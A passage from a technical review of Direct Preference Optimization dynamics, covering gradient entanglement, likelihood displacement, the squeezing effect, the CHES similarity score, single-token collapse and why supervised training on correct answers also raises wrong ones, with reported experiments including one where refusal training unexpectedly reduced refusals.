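For responses with words before and after the label, they also compared the gradients token by token. The inner product of the gradients for "positive" and "negative" was below zero, while the gradients for some of the words shared by both responses had a cosine similarity close to 1. The inner product for the whole response can therefore be above zero even when it is below zero at the label, the only token that matters.

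The experiment supports the shared-words explanation better than it supports the exact condition. The probability of the chosen response fell with both suffixes, even though the inner product stayed below the threshold and the equations therefore predicted a rise. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the first-order approximation being loose. Interference between pairs could also explain it, because "Positive sentiment" is the chosen response for some messages and the rejected one for others, so some pairs raise its probability while others lower it. Computing full gradients for every pair also takes a lot of computation, so some researchers use a predictor that needs less, the similarity of the responses' embeddings (the network's internal vectors for a text).

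### One dataset, two directions

Yuan and colleagues then ran DPO on two larger models, the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, with the same data and settings. They trained each model for one pass through TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The margin on held-out pairs grew in both models. In Mistral the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, while in Llama both tended to rise, especially towards the end. In each model the two log-probabilities also moved up and down together from step to step.

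When training is meant to make the rejected response rarer, as with unsafe answers, a rise in the probability of both responses is also a failure, and a developer who watches only the margin will not notice it.

These runs show the chosen and rejected probabilities moving together in models of a realistic size, but they are weaker evidence for the single-pair equations. The models never trained on the held-out pairs, so every change in those pairs' probabilities came from the gradients of other pairs. Neither model had supervised fine-tuning on summaries first, and a model that learns the general style of the summaries will make both good and bad ones more probable, which may be what happened with Llama.

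There is also a reason to expect a fall that has nothing to do with overlapping gradients. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, repeat an argument about responses that resemble the reference model's own output. Averaged over samples from the reference model, the change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

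where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only if the model hasn't changed. If the reference model gives two answers 0.5 each and training moves them to 0.8 and 0.2, their log-probabilities change by +0.47 and −0.92, an average loss of 0.22 nats. Developers often fine-tune on the chosen responses before they start DPO. The chosen responses then look much like samples from the reference model, and their average log-probability should fall as soon as the model moves.

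Rafailov and colleagues checked whether this fall is harmful by plotting it against summary quality, as judged by GPT-4. As the held-out chosen responses became less probable, quality first improved, then worsened past a certain point. Some fall therefore accompanies useful training, though this argument applies less directly to the Mistral run, where the reference model had not been trained on the chosen summaries.

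### The loss does not fix the level of the chosen response

Because the gradients of the two responses overlap, a single training step can lower the probability of the chosen response. Training can continue in that direction because the loss keeps falling. The loss approaches zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, provided the chosen response's probability stays above some fixed positive value.

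With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected one by 28 has a margin of 30 and a loss of 0.05. A model that has lowered them by 50 and 150 nats respectively has a margin of 100 and a loss of 0.00005. The second model has the lower loss, although it almost never writes the chosen response and the first writes it seven times as often as before.

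Lowering the rejected response's probability also widens the margin more easily than raising the chosen response's, because a log-probability can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the imbalance to the shape of the logarithm. Raising the chosen response's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.4 nats to the margin, while lowering the rejected response's by the same amount, from 0.101 to 0.001, adds 4.6.

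*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compares how sensitive the DPO loss is to the probabilities of the two responses. The loss is $\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability as to the chosen one's, and this ratio grows without bound as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. The paper concludes that DPO degenerates into merely suppressing rejected responses. The ratio is correct, but training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the ratio cancels and leaves $g^+-g^-$, the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, with equal weights. Any imbalance in the update must therefore come from the lengths of these two gradients.

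Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) give a more general result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that every response has its own parameter. A model then minimises the DPO loss if and only if its probability on all rejected responses goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability. Such a model can put nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset. They consider the assumptions less artificial than they look, since a typical dataset has one annotation per pair and the model has billions of parameters.

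Training does not necessarily reach a bad minimum. If every response had its own parameter, gradient descent would raise the parameters of chosen responses and lower those of rejected ones, as intended. The bad minima become a practical risk when responses share parameters. Fisch and colleagues also analyse one such case, a bag-of-words model, which scores a text only by how often each word occurs. In this model, DPO on one pair steadily lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability, and does so faster when the two responses are more alike.

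### Preferences that look certain

If annotators disagreed in the data, training would stop pushing the rejected response down once the margin reached a finite value. When 80% of annotators prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry model assigns a reward difference of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, and a DPO model that fits this exactly has a margin of $1.4/\beta$. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one response always wins, the reward difference is infinite and the optimal model gives the losing response a probability of zero. This holds for every positive $\beta$, so strengthening the penalty for drifting from the reference model does not change the result.

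Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but preferences often look unanimous when few people label each pair. If 80% of people prefer one response and three people chosen at random label the pair, all three will choose that response 51% of the time. With only one labeller, the preference always looks unanimous, and in this example the label favours the less popular response 20% of the time.

Their experiment used three possible answers, a uniform reference model and three comparisons, each observed once: A over B, B over C and A over C. They trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO ended up always choosing A at every penalty strength they tried. IPO, their alternative loss with a finite target for the margin, stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong.

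Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps the rewards finite, so the drift penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

When there are only three possible answers, probability taken from the losers has to go to the winner. A language model has countless other possible responses, so probability taken from the rejected response can go to those instead of the chosen one. The overfitting argument therefore shows that the rejected response's probability goes to zero, but not whether the chosen response's probability rises.

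### Whether a larger β or an earlier stop would help

The obvious reply is that nobody trains to the minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves mention early stopping as a way to limit the overfitting, and a larger $\beta$ makes the gradient fade sooner. How much each helps follows partly from the equations. Once the margin of an isolated pair is large, each step adds about $\eta\beta K e^{-\beta m}$ to it, where $K=\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2$. If $K$ stays roughly constant, the margin after $t$ steps is

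$$m\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\eta\beta^2Kt)$$

The margin has no upper limit at any $\beta$, but it grows very slowly. Training ten times as long adds $2.3/\beta$ nats, which is 23 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 2.3 at $\beta=1$. Fisch and colleagues write that $\beta$ can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but not change which solution the model approaches. That is right in the limit, but in a run of ordinary length, $\beta$ still has a large influence on how close the model gets to that solution.

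Experiments by Rafailov and colleagues show that a larger $\beta$ and earlier stopping both work against over-training, at least on this task. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, at seven values of $\beta$. The value of $\beta$ affected how far the models were from the reference model at the end of one epoch. As that distance increased, the quality of the summaries rose and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty did best after only a quarter of the epoch. Neither DPO's loss nor its accuracy on preference pairs was a useful guide to the quality of the summaries, so developers need an outside evaluation to know when to stop.

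Neither a larger $\beta$ nor a shorter run changes the direction in which the chosen response's probability moves. In the single-step equations, $\beta$ appears only in $C$, which scales both changes equally, so the sign of each change depends only on the gradients. If a pair starts with a high overlap and a longer rejected gradient, the chosen response's probability falls from the first step, and either remedy only makes the fall smaller.

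Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Yan and colleagues trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible responses. The chosen responses first became more probable and declined only much later, so stopping early would have kept the gain. However, the network saw the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracks individual chosen responses in language models. Of those that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. Stopping at the first checkpoint would have limited their decline but not prevented it, because it had already begun.

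Training also has to stop at the same point for every pair in the dataset. In the bag-of-words analysis, pairs with nearly identical responses deteriorate fastest, while pairs with clearly different responses need more training. Fisch and colleagues conclude that stopping early enough to protect the nearly identical pairs leaves the clearly different ones underfitted.

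## Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable, other responses must become more probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss decreases. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

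Displacement is often benign in chat, where a prompt has many good answers. Razin and colleagues see DPO's success in training chat models as a sign that benign displacement is common. In mathematics, few of the possible answers are correct, so almost any displacement does damage.

Any one long response has a probability close to zero, so lowering that probability frees almost none for other responses. The shift matters at individual tokens, where probabilities are large and a change can also affect other text the model writes. Researchers disagree about which tokens gain probability.

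### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, look for the answer in the softmax. Suppose that only the last layer of the network trains, and that a training step pushes down the log-probability of one token, $y$. The logits then change by

$$\Delta z_y=-s\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_i=s\,p_i\quad\text{for every other token } i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ before the step and $s$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and on the size of the layer's input. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so the most probable token gets the largest lift.

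Take four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and let $s$ be 1. Pushing down D, the least likely token, changes the four logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. The table gives the resulting probabilities, and those from pushing down B or A instead:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down B | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.877 | 0.595 |
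| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

A, the most likely token, gained 0.103, but D had only 0.01 to lose. Nearly all of A's gain came from B and C, although the step targeted only D. This is the squeezing effect. When the step pushes down A instead, all the other tokens gain.

Substituting the logit changes into the softmax gives a simple condition. For a small step, a token $i$ other than $y$ gains probability exactly when

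$$p_i+p_y>\sum_j p_j^2$$

The sum on the right measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is 0.25 for four equally likely tokens, 0.54 in the example, and close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability. When the step pushes down D, another token gains only if its probability is above 0.53, so only A gains. When the step pushes down A, the 0.70 on the left already exceeds 0.54, so every other token gains. The squeeze is therefore worst when the distribution is highly concentrated and the training step pushes down a token that was already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland prove that the token pushed down always loses probability and that the most probable of the others always gains. Whether the remaining tokens gain or lose depends on the distribution.

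This may explain why DPO tends to work better on on-policy pairs. A rejected response that the model wrote itself consists mostly of tokens to which the model gives high probability, so DPO often pushes down tokens like A. A response by a person or another model contains more tokens like D. Ren and Sutherland did not test this directly, because they tracked a fixed set of responses, whereas on-policy training keeps generating new ones.

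The four-token example leaves out that DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text and only the last layer trains, the chosen token's logit rises by $s$, the rejected token's falls by $s$, and the two pushes cancel on every other logit. With C as the chosen token and D as the rejected one, C rises from 0.09 to 0.21, while A, the most likely token, falls from 0.70 to 0.61. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token cannot lose probability in this setting, and conclude that the squeezing effect does not fully explain displacement.

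Ren and Sutherland accept the cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the two responses are dissimilar. Once the responses differ by a word, each later token follows different text, so the push down on a rejected token has no matching push up after the same text. They leave the interaction between the two pushes in long responses to future work.

### Squeezing in language models

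Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and of several kinds of text the models had not trained on, including random strings of words and ChatGPT's rephrasings of both responses. All of these log-probabilities fell during DPO. They fell faster for rephrasings of rejected responses than for rephrasings of chosen ones, so the training carried over to similar text.

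To find the missing probability, they recorded the log-probability of the model's current most likely token at each position in each chosen response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight epochs. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90.

The model's predictions had become more concentrated, but the measurement does not show that its original top tokens had gained probability, because Ren and Sutherland picked the top token afresh each time. A token that was rare at the start and became the top token during training would also raise the sum.

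Another result fits the squeezing effect more closely: when a model had more supervised fine-tuning before DPO, the probabilities of its other responses fell faster during DPO. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes predictions more concentrated and can make rejected responses less likely, and both changes should strengthen the squeezing effect.

The other result comes from an attempt to weaken it. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely when DPO began. They compared this model with one that had trained only on the chosen responses before DPO:

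| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Training on bad answers made the model slightly worse at first but better after DPO. The log-probability of the top tokens also rose more slowly than in the ordinary run. The modified model had seen twice as many responses before DPO, which may explain some of the improvement. The judges did not compare degenerate answers, such as those that repeat a phrase.

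### The direction of the update

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the layers below the last one. These layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, called its unembedding, $W_v$, and the token's logit is the inner product $W_v\cdot h$. When the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. The logit of any other token $z$ therefore changes in proportion to

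$$W_z\cdot(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-})$$

Tokens gain probability if their vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, whether or not they were likely before.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how the wrong token can win. Let the first number be high for negative answers and the second stand for some unrelated property:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
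|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | +0.5 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, −1) | −2.0 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +1.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The step moves the hidden state by half the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never", which is (−1, 2). Because "Never" is more negative than "No", this difference points away from negative answers, and "Yes" gains the most probability. The loss still falls, because the log margin of "No" over "Never" grows from 1.8 to 4.3 nats. The example keeps the token vectors fixed. In a real model they train too, which helps the chosen token, so whether its probability rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

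In real models, the difference vector is often mostly at right angles to the chosen token's vector. Razin and colleagues split it into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The second part was longer in all six cases they examined. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the first part had length 0.16 and the second had length 3.14.

They then ran DPO on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement, and the answer was one token. The models first had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on such answers, then 100 steps of DPO. The figures are averages over up to ten runs with different prompts:

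| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
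| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to harmless variants of the chosen token, such as "yes" with a space in front instead of without one. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

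The table makes the harm look more lasting than it was, because each fall is the largest between any two steps of a run, which need not be the first and the last. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average by step 5. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the top three gainers in any run, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. In Gemma-2B, "No" was among the top gainers in all ten runs at steps 5, 25 and 100, while "yes" made the top three in only two runs and "Yeah" in one, both at step 5. When Razin and colleagues left out the supervised fine-tuning, tokens of opposite meaning gained probability only in Gemma-2B.

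The runs still show that displacement does not require small models, large datasets or long responses, which earlier explanations had blamed. It occurred in an eight-billion-parameter model with one prompt and one-token answers. Yuan and colleagues' proof that DPO works as intended on single tokens does not apply to these runs, because it assumes that only the last layer is trained.

### Scoring pairs by similarity

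For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts how far the chosen response will fall. Add up the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and call the sum $S^+$. Do the same for the rejected response to get $S^-$. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES}=S^+\!\cdot S^--\lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

The score is high when the rejected response's sum is long and points in the same direction as the preferred response's sum, $S^+$. If $S^+$ is (2, 0), a rejected sum of (3, 1) gives a score of 2, and a rejected sum of (1, 3) gives −2.

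The CHES formula closely resembles the condition for gradient entanglement, in which the chosen response's probability falls when $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ exceeds $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$. CHES uses hidden states in place of gradients, so a developer can compute it by running the model once over the dataset. In the full theory, every pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, and CHES approximates this by setting them all to one. On average, just over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked.

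They tested the score on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They ranked the pairs by CHES, took five sets of 512 (the lowest-scoring pairs, those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest-scoring pairs), and ran one epoch of DPO on each set separately. The probability of the chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring set. It fell in the other four, and fell further in sets with higher scores. They found a similar pattern on AlpacaFarm and with IPO. Two simpler measures did not predict the falls: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the similarity of the hidden states at the end of the two responses.

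Response length may explain some of this success. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of the two responses were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. To remove this bias when filtering data, Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised score, which replaces each sum with an average over the response's tokens.

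### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The clearest case of catastrophic displacement comes from an attempt to make models safer. Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful instructions, and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to every request. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen response; otherwise, a reward model picked the better answer. The models already refused most of the requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests.

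One epoch of DPO on these pairs lowered the share of training requests that Gemma refused from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the share that Llama refused from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell similarly on requests that the models had not trained on. Nothing in the training data favoured compliance over refusal. Before training, Llama had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email afterwards.

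Razin and colleagues trained separate models on the pairs with two refusals and on those with two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both. The drop therefore doesn't depend on pairs of two refusals, though these were an obvious possible cause because they resemble the "No" over "Never" case. Both kinds of pair also tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal.

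Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop, and refusal rates rose instead. Adding an NLL term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less. The log-probabilities of the chosen responses do not follow the same order:

| Training | Change in chosen responses, Gemma-2B-IT (nats) | Change in chosen responses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (nats) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
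| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose most |
| DPO on all pairs with an NLL term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Rose less |

In the filtered runs, the chosen refusals still became far less probable, but other refusals must have gained probability. Filtering thus made the displacement benign without stopping it. A developer who judged these runs by the chosen responses' log-probability would have picked the wrong run.

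The experiment had only about 370 requests available for training, so the filtered set contained roughly 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals dropped again when more were kept. A single epoch on so few pairs means far fewer updates than one on the full set, and none of the runs used a random 5% for comparison. Less training alone could explain why refusals didn't drop, but not why they rose. Razin and colleagues also chose the largest learning rate at which training remained stable, which was 50 times the rate in the CHES percentile test and probably made the damage worse.

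Sampling answers from the model itself (on-policy) did not prevent harmful displacement in this experiment. Razin and colleagues also trained on off-policy pairs from SORRY-Bench, each with one refusal and one non-refusal generated by other models. With these pairs, the chosen responses became more probable and refusals did not drop. The learning rate was also five times lower, which may have contributed to the different outcome, but the comparison suggests that a clear difference between the two responses can matter more than which model generated them.

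### A shift that both responses share

In a more extreme failure, the probability goes to a token unrelated to either response. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses to driving situations by the severity of their physical consequences. Their loss compares the average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. The trained model gave the best response the highest score in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But when it generated text, it repeated the fragment "textt". That one token gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost, and 96% of the model's samples were degenerate.

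Li and colleagues compared the hidden states of the trained model with those of the original one on the same text. At position $t$ the difference is $h_t-h_t^{\text{base}}$, and its average over a response's $T$ positions is

$$\bar b=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_t-h_t^{\text{base}}\right)$$

They average this again over a set of rejected responses and call the result the common-mode offset. The cosine similarity between the offsets of chosen and rejected responses ranged from 0.83 to 0.996, so training had moved the hidden states of both in nearly the same direction.

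A preference loss depends on the difference between two scores, so lowering both equally leaves it unchanged. Suppose the most likely next token leads "textt" by 20 nats, and the offset raises the logit of "textt" by 35 nats relative to the other tokens. "Textt" now leads by 15 nats, and the log-probability of every ordinary token is about 15 nats lower. This happens in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the margin between their scores hardly changes. For four collapsed runs, Li and colleagues added only the offset to the original model's hidden states. Both scores fell by 15 to 65 nats per token, but the margin changed by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list.

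Several interventions show that the offset causes the collapse:

- Injecting the offset into an untrained copy of the model made the collapse token dominate the output on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size did not produce a collapse.
- Removing half of the offset's effect on the logits of a collapsed model lowered the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Blocking only "textt" left 22% degenerate, because another rare token took its place.
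- Centring, which subtracts the offset from the hidden states of rejected responses when computing the loss, prevented the collapse in the Llama-2 driving run. The model could no longer improve its loss by lowering all rejected responses through the offset. Most of the offset was still there, but it no longer pointed at a single token.

Li and colleagues tried 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 of them collapsed under this loss. Six collapsed within three passes over the data, and the other eight in longer runs of up to 18 passes. A single token took over in 12 of the 14, while the other two models cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B did not collapse even after 18 passes.

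Preventing the collapse does not guarantee good text. On UltraFeedback, a reward model preferred samples from a run with centring alone over the original model's samples on only 20% of prompts. Li and colleagues therefore added penalties on the size of the offset or on how strongly it lifts any token, and kept an NLL term in the loss. On the driving data, this combination prevented collapse in four base models, with pairwise ranking accuracy between 94% and 96%. With the NLL term but no control of the offset, 71% of the lost probability in a Llama-2 run still went to one rare token. On UltraFeedback, the full method won on 65% of prompts, no better than ordinary DPO.

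### Why ordinary DPO did not collapse

The offset also appeared under ordinary DPO, but it stayed small and no token came to dominate. Li and colleagues explain this by the margin at which each loss's gradient nearly vanishes. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO reaches that point when the margin of the whole response is 50 nats, or about 0.3 nats per token for their UltraFeedback responses, which averaged 182 tokens. The per-token ranking loss with $\beta$ at 0.12 reaches it only at 42 nats per token.

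They compared the losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs with Llama-2-7B. SimPO is a variant of DPO that also scores responses by their average log-probability per token, without a reference model:

| Loss | Passes over the data | Margin at which the push nearly stops (nats per token) | Degenerate samples | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 3 | 42 | 99% | 25% |
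| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 3 | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 3 | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 9 | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 3 | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 9 | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not help, so DPO's protection does not come from its reference model. The short SimPO run damaged the model in a different way. Few of its samples counted as degenerate, but the reward model scored the original model's sample higher on 90% of prompts. In SimPO runs of this kind, the lost probability spread thinly over many unlikely tokens, and samples became strings of unrelated words, which a check for repetition does not detect.

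SimPO did better from a more usual starting point. When Li and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3-8B that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and used the settings of SimPO's developers, no single token came to dominate. After three passes over the data, the model had improved and its win rate was 63%. After nine passes, the win rate had fallen to 34%, although ranking accuracy on held-out pairs had risen from 67% to 75%.

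Across 17 UltraFeedback runs with Llama-2, models with higher ranking accuracy on held-out data tended to produce text that a reward model rated worse (rank correlation −0.78). The runs used different losses, so the correlation partly reflects that the most aggressive losses produce both the most accurate ranking and the worst text.

### Which explanation fits which training

The three explanations differ on which tokens gain the lost probability. Squeezing favours tokens that were already likely, but the tokens that took over in *ECHO* typically began 17 to 39 nats below the model's most likely tokens, and squeezing would have made them even rarer. The difference seems to come mostly from the loss. Li and colleagues found that, at positions in rejected responses, the original model's ten most likely tokens received 77% of the lost probability under DPO and 2% under the per-token ranking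 loss. Ordinary DPO therefore behaves much as Ren and Sutherland expect, and the common-mode offset dominates only when a loss pushes much harder or for much longer.

The 77% figure is consistent with both squeezing and embedding geometry. The ten most likely tokens at a position often include variants of the same word, which have similar vectors, so both explanations predict that some of them gain probability. The single-token experiments favour geometry, because Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen token's probability cannot fall when the hidden state is fixed. But in long responses, where training pushes on the chosen and rejected tokens in different contexts, both mechanisms can operate at once.

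They lead to different advice about data. To limit squeezing, a developer should use rejected responses to which the model assigns high probability, which favours on-policy sampling. To limit the effect of similar embeddings, the two responses should differ clearly, and two samples from the same model often don't. The refusal experiment used likely responses, but the pairs were very similar, and the results were poor. Sampling many on-policy answers and pairing those that differ most would satisfy both conditions, but none of the three groups tested this.

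It is also hard to tell in advance whether displacement will do harm. CHES predicts how far the chosen response will fall, but Razin and colleagues leave open the general question of which responses will replace it. The offset may give some warning of collapse onto a single token. In seven of nine base models that Li and colleagues tracked closely, the token that took over was among the eight that the offset lifted most before the collapse, in one case 1,200 steps before. They found this in finished runs and have not yet used it to stop a run before it collapses.

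## Why training on correct answers alone does not separate them from wrong ones

DPO can lower the probability of a good answer because it pushes down a bad answer that resembles it. Training on correct answers alone cannot fail in this way, since it never pushes a sampled answer down. But the same resemblance passes part of each upward push on to wrong answers. The argument has three premises:

1. A correct and a wrong solution to the same problem share most of their text.
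2. Raising the probability of the correct solution also raises the probability of the text it shares with the wrong one.
3. The supervised loss has no term for the wrong solution, so nothing pushes it back down.

Together they imply that wrong solutions tend to become more probable along with correct ones. Whether the margin shrinks depends on which of the two gains more.

### The margin after a positive-only step

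A supervised step moves the parameters along the chosen response's gradient only, so $\Delta\theta=C\,g^+$, where $C$ is now simply the step size. The first-order approximation used for DPO gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\,\lVert g^+\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C\,g^+\!\cdot g^-$$

$$\Delta\delta_\theta\approx C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\right)$$

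Training on the chosen response always raises its log-probability. It also raises the rejected response's log-probability whenever the inner product of the two responses' gradients is positive, and raises it by more than the chosen response's when that inner product exceeds $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$.

The expression for the margin is the same one that gave the change in the chosen response under DPO. For small steps, the pairs on which DPO lowers the chosen response are therefore exactly the pairs on which positive-only training narrows the margin. This is because an inner product is symmetric. A push along $g^+$ changes the margin by as much as a push of the same strength along $g^+-g^-$ changes the chosen response. The three cases from the DPO analysis become:

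| $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$, $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Chosen response under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 3 | +4C | +3C | +1C | +1C |
| 4, 9, 5 | +4C | +5C | −1C | −1C |
| 9, 4, 5 | +9C | +5C | +4C | +4C |

The earlier example with 7 and 8 apples shows where the narrowing comes from. Under the same assumptions, each number starts with probability 0.5, and every later word starts with probability 0.9 after "7" and 0.6 after "8". A push up on the chosen response raises the log-probability of "7" by 0.5C and lowers that of "8" by 0.5C, which widens the margin by C. Every later word gains 0.02C after "7" and 0.08C after "8", where its probability starts lower, so each shared word narrows the margin by 0.06C. After seven shared words, the total log-probability of the wrong solution rises, and after 17 it rises more than that of the correct one.

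The condition may also become easier to meet as training goes on. The chosen response's gradient gets shorter as the response becomes more probable, so $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ shrinks faster than $g^+\!\cdot g^-$. If the angle between the gradients stayed the same, every pair with a positive inner product would eventually start to lose margin. In a real network the angle also changes, so whether this happens can only be determined by measurement.

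### Rejected answers rise in supervised training

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF and tracked the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers. The two rose together, and some rejected answers became more probable than the chosen ones. They attribute this to the lack of a penalty on rejected answers, which is the third premise above.

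Much of this rise probably occurs because a pretrained model is learning what a chatbot's replies look like, and both the good and bad answers are examples of such replies. Hong and colleagues interpret the rise partly as adaptation to dialogue. A stricter test would use a model that has already learned to answer questions, along with answers written by that model.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared positive-only training, DPO and a combination of the two on the same samples, using Llama-2-70B-chat, a model now long out of date. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They added the human-written solution to the correct ones so that every problem had a chosen response. They then formed ten pairs per problem, and 55,000 to 60,000 pairs remained after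 they removed overlong solutions and problems without a wrong answer.

Training on the chosen solutions alone raised the log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected solutions, and the two stayed close. Training on the human-written solutions instead hardly raised the log-probability of the model's own correct solutions and left a slightly wider gap between them and the rejected ones. Only the combined loss, which adds an NLL term to DPO, both raised the log-probability of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones.

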